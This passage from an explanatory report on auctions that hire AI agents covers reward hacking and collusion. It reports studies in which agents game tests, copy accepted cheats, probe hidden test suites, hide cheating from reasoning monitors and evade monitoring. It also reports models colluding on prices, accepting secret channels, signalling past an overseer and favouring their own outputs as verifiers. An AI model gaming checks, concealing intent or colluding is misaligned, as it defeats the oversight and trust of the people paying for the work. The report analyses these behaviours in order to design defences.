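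Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label makes a difference. A cheat in the record also shows agents how to pass a test that correct code can't pass, which would explain why many copy it even after a rejection. If the second explanation is right, a principal that publishes a cheat along with the fine for it may teach the cheat to more bidders than it deters.

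Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

Some of the effect carried over to new work. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated on a second problem.

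The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents were teammates with no money at stake, so the experiments don't show how competing bidders would react to a real fine. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Bidders can copy only work they can see, so keeping rejected cheats out of any shared record also seems wise, but Vaid didn't test whether this stops cheating from spreading.

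### Hidden tests and a way to give up

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests from models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

Hidden tests had an advantage in this experiment because a model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary wrong answer it has never seen. Real tests more often fail because they cover too little, and incomplete work can pass such tests whether or not the bidder sees them.

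Bidders may also discover hidden tests. METR found that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat were aimed at uncovering a hidden test suite. Bidders also learn something about the checks from every verdict. Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures, raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. A principal should therefore limit the number of verdicts each bidder gets and vary the checks from job to job.

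Clear instructions reduce cheating in some models. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when its instructions were to stop and explain any flawed test. On larger software tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. On impossible computer-use tasks, telling Claude Opus 4.6 not to cheat raised its rate from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to *Reward Hacking*. In an auction, the principal can put such a warning in the task description, but the operator writes the rest of the bidder's instructions.

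Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop was more effective. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, and most of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat even though they could abort.

The outcome-based auction makes giving up expensive. A winner facing bidder 3's 129 receives 81 for a pass and pays 129 for an honest failure, so it is 210 better off getting faulty work accepted than admitting failure. If it could return the job for an exit fee of 30, that gain would fall to 111. But a fee set too low would encourage bidders to overpromise.

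### Independent verifiers

A second verifier can help even if it misses many cheats. Suppose an independent reviewer never rejects sound work and catches 42% of bidder 4's gamed passes, the lowest rate that Zhong and colleagues' monitors achieved. The share of bidder 4's faulty work that gets through falls from 0.6 to about 0.35, its apparent net value falls from 131 to 94, and bidder 3 wins again.

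The verifiers must make different mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses 35% of cheats and their errors are unrelated, only about 12% get past both. But a reviewer that shares a model with the bidder can still be useful, at least on short problems with one known flaw. In Vaid's experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the cheating agents rejected 171 of 172 cheats.

The reviewer also needs to be capable enough to catch a dishonest bidder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model carried out a hidden second task while another tried to detect it. The detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. A cheap reviewer may therefore work well until an operator upgrades its bidder.

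### Later audits and fines

The principal can also pay on the first verdict and audit the work later. Suppose audits catch a gamed pass with probability q. When they do, the principal treats the job as a failure, which costs the bidder 210, and adds an extra fine F. Gaming the verifier then doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × 210 ≤ q × F, or F ≥ 210(1 − q)/q

| Chance of catching a gamed pass | Extra fine needed |
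|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 |
| 0.25 | 630 |
| 0.1 | 1,890 |
| 0.05 | 3,990 |
| 0.01 | 20,790 |

The chance q is the share of jobs the principal audits times the chance that an audit detects a gamed pass. If the principal audits every job but detects only 42% of gamed passes, it needs an extra fine of 290. If it audits a tenth of the jobs with the same detection rate, it needs about 4,790. If the principal can collect at most an extra 210, audits have to detect at least half of all gamed passes.

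A fine of this size removes the whole gain from gaming, so bidders again do best by reporting their success probability. A much smaller penalty can be enough to change the winner. Bidder 4 gains only 2.2 per job by winning. If the principal reversed a tenth of Bidder 4's gamed passes with no extra fine, Bidder 4 would lose 0.42 × 0.1 × 210 = 8.8 on average, and winning would no longer be worthwhile. But if 90% of Bidder 4's faulty work passed, it would gain 46.3 per job, and the principal would need an extra fine of about 525. The principal can't rely on a small fine because it can't know in advance how good the next bidder is at gaming the verifier.

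Large fines also make false accusations costly. With q at 0.1, a bidder caught gaming ends up 2,100 worse off than one that passes. If audits wrongly flagged 1% of bidder 3's sound work as gaming, the bidder would lose an average of 18.9 per job, almost its entire profit of 19.

False accusations are a practical concern. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR searched for cheating by o3. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR first inspected unusually high-scoring runs by hand. When it found cheating, it examined every run on that task and found many more attempts. On tasks with a fixed maximum score, a high score wasn't suspicious, so METR had another model flag possible cases. Both methods produced a very high rate of false alarms. In a task auction graded pass or fail, a pass isn't suspicious either. A person should probably confirm each suspected case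 before the principal imposes a fine.

Waiting longer before the final audit can raise q, because some faults appear only in use. But the principal has to hold a deposit in the meantime. At q = 0.1, the deposit would have to be 2,019 credits, to cover the 129 that a failed job costs the bidder and the extra fine of 1,890. At 5% annual interest, tying up that much for six months costs about 50 credits, more than twice bidder 3's profit. If the wait raised q to 0.5, a deposit of 339 would be enough, and tying it up would cost 8.5 credits. Delay is therefore worthwhile only for work whose faults are likely to appear during the wait.

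### Why gamed work becomes harder to catch

Audits will probably catch a smaller share of gamed passes as bidders become more capable. Li's comparison of coding agents suggested that better programmers make more convincing mistakes. A principal's auditing model may also be weaker than the model it checks.

Penalties can also train bidders to hide their cheating. Vaid describes earlier research in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the model was penalized during training for any cheating the monitor found. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. Fines could have the same effect if an operator trains its bidder on profits. Work that passes by undetected cheating earns as much as sound work, so training would reward cheating that auditors miss.

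GPT-6 Astra shows how hard the resulting evidence can be to interpret. It never attacked the planted shortcut in OpenAI's test, while its predecessor did in more than half of cases. But when told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, and its reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. It also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that the lack of attacks in its test doesn't prove Astra would respect limits elsewhere. Two months earlier, METR had warned that if future models showed much less visible misbehavior, the reason might be that they had learned to evade detection.

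A principal would face the same ambiguity. The share of audited jobs in which it finds cheating is the true rate of cheating times the chance that an audit detects it. If that share falls from 4% to 1%, bidders may be cheating less often, or audits may be detecting less of the cheating that occurs.

The principal can measure the auditors separately by mixing known cheats into the work they review. If they find 30 of 50, they recognise about 60% of cheats of that kind, though probably fewer of kinds that nobody has seen before. The principal can test bidders with tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, which no sound work can pass, so a pass proves that the bidder gamed the check. It would need to compensate honest bidders for time spent on these jobs and shouldn't fine them for failing. A capable bidder might recognise the planted jobs and behave well only on those. The principal can avoid this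 problem by auditing real jobs, provided it chooses which ones after delivery.

Auditors can also use far more computation on one job than the bidder did, and rerun the work in conditions the bidder never saw. A principal that keeps the delivered work and a log of how the bidder produced it can check both again with a stronger model a year later, as long as it still holds a deposit or can reach the operator. METR also credits OpenAI for not training its models against monitors of their reasoning, because this reduces the pressure to conceal. But an outside principal can't see how an operator trains its bidder, and may never see the bidder's reasoning.

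## Collusion and multiple identities

A truthful mechanism makes honesty the best strategy for a bidder acting alone, but it doesn't protect the principal when two bidders coordinate their bids or when one operator enters the auction under two names.

In the running example, bidder 3 wins against bidder 2's net value of 110, so it receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. If bidder 2 stays out, the next-best offer is bidder 1's 75. Bidder 3 then receives 135 if it succeeds and pays 75 if it fails, so it is 35 better off either way. Its expected profit rises from 19 to 54, and the principal's payoff falls from 110 to 75. Bidder 2 would have earned nothing by bidding, so it gains from any share of the 35. If bidder 1 stays out too, bidder 3 receives the full 210 for success and pays nothing for failure, which leaves the principal with nothing.

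Bidder 2 has little reason to break such a deal. If it bids honestly, it still loses to bidder 3. To win, it would have to declare more than 129, and it would then lose 19 on average.

A first-price version of the rule, in which the winner gives up its own declared net value, makes the deal harder to sustain. Bidder 3 would have to declare just over 75 to collect the gain. Bidder 2 could then declare 76, win and earn 34, so bidder 3 would have to pay it about that much, nearly the whole gain, to stay out. Repeated auctions make such deals easier to sustain, because a bidder that breaks a deal loses its share of later ones.

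### Copies of one model

Members of a human cartel have to find each other and agree on terms. AI bidders may not need to do either, because one operator can run several of them and bidders from different operators may be copies of the same model.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of the same model bid alike without communicating in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts and had the resulting 60 agents bid in first-price auctions. They then removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the details of the order. The remaining parts had a correlation of 0.053 between agents built on the same model and 0.0001 between agents built on different models. The same-model correlation is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls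 how random a model's answers are, from 0.3 to 1.

Similar bids can hurt a principal that pays the lowest ask. Suppose two bidders' asks are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 credits. The lower ask averages 33 credits if the two are independent and 50 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.053 between the asks would raise the average price by less than one credit over the independent case. Each bidder's own record looks the same whether or not the asks are correlated, so a principal that audits bidders one at a time can't detect the difference.

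Under second-price rules, similar honest bids help the principal. If two copies of bidder 3 compete, each faces a rival worth 129, so the winner's expected profit is zero. But both copies could reason their way to the same dishonest bid. If their only other rival is bidder 1, they could both declare 76, and each would win half the time and earn 26.5 on average. Either could double its profit by declaring slightly more, but a model that expects its copy to make the same choice might not try. Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this kind of reasoning.

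### Experiments with language models

Most experiments on collusion between language models involve sellers that post prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents price competing products for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. In theory, competition leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

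When the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. When it stressed profit instead, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. In a 2026 replication, GPT-5.2's prices averaged 1.79 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues also planted a warning about price wars in the GPT-4 agents' notes, and the agents responded by raising their prices.

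The wording of instructions also affected how agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for a prize that both valued equally, in a first-price auction where competition should push bids up to the full value. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the prize's value when the agents were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when they were reminded that higher bids win more often. An operator could therefore weaken competition with one innocent-looking sentence, perhaps without meaning to.

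In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which high prices break down. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One that values long-run profit, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
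| Three that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four that value long-run profit | 11% |
| Five that value long-run profit | 3% |

Adding a third seller raised prices further, but adding more sellers eventually restored competition. The difference in model size hardly helped, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four developers and found that having four sellers in a market didn't ensure competition. Markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of it, but only because they set prices above the monopoly level.

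*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a market in which buyers and sellers both bid. Five sellers with costs of $80 traded with five buyers who valued the goods at $100, so the competitive price was $90. All the agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't exchange messages | $87.71 | $613 |
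| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. Without messages, sellers didn't ask for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. The difference in trade prices was small enough to be due to chance, and coordination didn't clearly raise profits, since sellers that ask too much make fewer sales. The overseer lowered prices, partly by limiting sellers it caught colluding to five-character messages, though some then signalled with arrows and emojis. But the overseer made almost no difference once the CEO sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with low margins.

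Models also differ in how willing they are to collude when offered the means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models a secret channel to one other player, or secret strategy hints, in competitive games. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the tools as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen 58% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same pattern. A model that refuses can still prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude as its partner for the hints, so only 3% of its offers led to one.

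A model may also propose a deal unprompted. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business and later noted that the coordination had worked.

### Verifiers that favor a bidder

Bidders can also collude with the verifier. Suppose the verifier agrees to pass everything bidder 1 delivers. Bidder 1 can then claim to be certain of passing and beat bidder 3's 129. It collects 81 every time, for a profit of 51 after its cost, and could offer the verifier up to 51 per job. The principal receives work worth 105 on average and pays 81, so it keeps 24 instead of 110.

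A verifier built on the same model as the bidder might favor it even if the two haven't colluded. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which language models rated their own output more favorably than other models' output. False passes caused by this leniency, like other false passes, would help unreliable bidders most. But sharing a model doesn't always make a verifier lenient, as the reviewer in Vaid's experiment showed.

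Using a different developer's model as the verifier may help less than it seems. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. The principal can make bribery harder by choosing the verifier at random after delivery and paying it the same fee whatever the verdict, but still needs occasional audits to check whether the verifiers share a blind spot.

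### One bidder under several names

False-name bidding means entering an auction as several bidders. In an auction for a single task, an extra name can't raise the winner's payment, since another bid can only raise W. When tasks are worth more together, extra names can be very profitable.

Suppose two tasks are worth 100 together and nothing separately, and one agent can do each at a cost of 10. There are no rivals. If the agent bids under one name, VCG pays it everything the principal gains from its work, which is 100. Under two names, each doing one task, the calculation for each name is:

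Payment = 100 − 10 (the other name's cost) − 0 (what the others could achieve without this name) = 90

The agent collects 180 for the same work, and the principal loses 80. If the project had five tasks, each costing 10, the agent would receive 100 using one name, or 300 using five names, at 60 per name.

Competition removes the gain from bidding under several names only if rivals can replace each name separately. Suppose a rival offers both tasks as a package for 40. The agent then receives 40 if it bids under one name, but 60 if it bids under two, because each name receives 30. If the rival also offers each task separately for 20, each name receives only 20, and the agent gains nothing by splitting.

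*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes the same problem in auctions that sell several goods. In the paper's example, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. VCG charges the bidder 12 if it uses one name and 5 + 5 = 10 if it uses two. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of goods can always choose the best allocation and also make honest bidding under a single name a dominant strategy. They also show that VCG is safe from false names under certain conditions, for example when the goods are substitutes, but software tasks that have to work together usually aren't substitutes.

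An auction rule can protect against colluding groups without protecting against false names, and vice versa. Replacing VCG also has a drawback. According to *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022), mechanisms immune to false names perform poorly on total value, at least when the bidders know one another's valuations.

### A principal that misstates the bids

The principal can cheat too. In the running example, it could tell bidder 3 that the next-best net value was 128 instead of 110. Bidder 3 would then receive 82 for success and pay 128 for failure, and its expected profit would fall from 19 to 1. Bidder 3 can't see its rivals' bids, so it couldn't distinguish the false 128 from a real bid.

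In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would notice. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Bidders that expect this will treat a second-price auction as a first-price one and stop bidding honestly.

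Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction can have any two, but not all three, of these properties: sealed bids, truth-telling as a dominant strategy, and credibility. They assume that bidders' private values come independently from the same distribution and that only winners pay.

| Format | Sealed bids | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
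| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the price is the winner's own bid, so the auctioneer cannot change it by misstating the second bid. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent a rival to keep the price rising, but the last real bidder might drop out. In the task auction, a principal that pushed W past 110 without knowing bidder 3's limit would risk having no one to do the work. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction also loses its credibility if the seller has private information about its own cost. A similar problem may arise when a principal keeps the value of a task private.

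Cryptography offers a way around the three-way choice. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) describes an auction in which bidders commit to hidden bids and then reveal them. Existing designs for AI agents often rely on trust instead. *IEMAS*, for example, has a trusted intermediary collect the bids and calculate the payments.

### Remedies and their costs

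Verified identity is the most direct remedy for false names. The principal ties each bidder to an operator and accepts one bid per operator, but this delays entry, may exclude small operators and doesn't stop two real firms from colluding. Xu and colleagues studied auctions for the right to assemble Ethereum blocks, where the bidders aren't language models, and traced 40 bidding names to 23 operators. Grouping the names by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

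A principal could also look for names that bid alike. Xu and colleagues' test flagged 95.8% of the known pairs with a common operator, but also 5.4% of other pairs. At that rate, it would flag about ten of the 190 pairs among 20 unrelated bidders. The test also can't distinguish a conspiracy from one operator lawfully using several names.

A reserve price limits the damage without identifying anyone. If the principal announces in advance that W will never be below 100, bidder 2's withdrawal costs it 10 instead of 35. But if bidder 1 is the only bidder available, the principal turns down work with an expected net value of 75. To choose a good reserve, the principal also needs some idea of what honest competition would produce, and past auctions are a poor guide if bidders were already colluding.

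Inviting bidders at random makes it harder for colluding bidders to plan. If the principal invites 4 of 20 qualified bidders, two particular conspirators are both invited only about 3% of the time. However, the best bidder is invited only 20% of the time. An operator can also get more invitations by registering more names, so random selection depends on verified identity.

Inviting bidders from several model suppliers gives mixed results. In Lee's experiment, markets with more than one model were no less collusive on average than single-model markets. Only the market with all four models did significantly better, and adding Gemini made prices worse. A principal should therefore test the mix it plans to use, and may have to accept weaker bidders for the sake of variety.

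Telling bidders not to collude is easy but unreliable. Lee describes a 2026 study of pairs of competing models in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt didn't.

The principal can also limit what bidders learn about each other. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds moved toward competitive prices. The two designs differed in several ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole effect.

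Hiding bids in a second-price auction makes it harder for conspirators to check on each other, but it also makes it harder for the winner to check the principal's account of the second-best bid. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the winner can check its payment using only its own bid, and conspirators have a reason to betray each other. However, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, and about a third of the models Dube tested couldn't find the best first-price bid.
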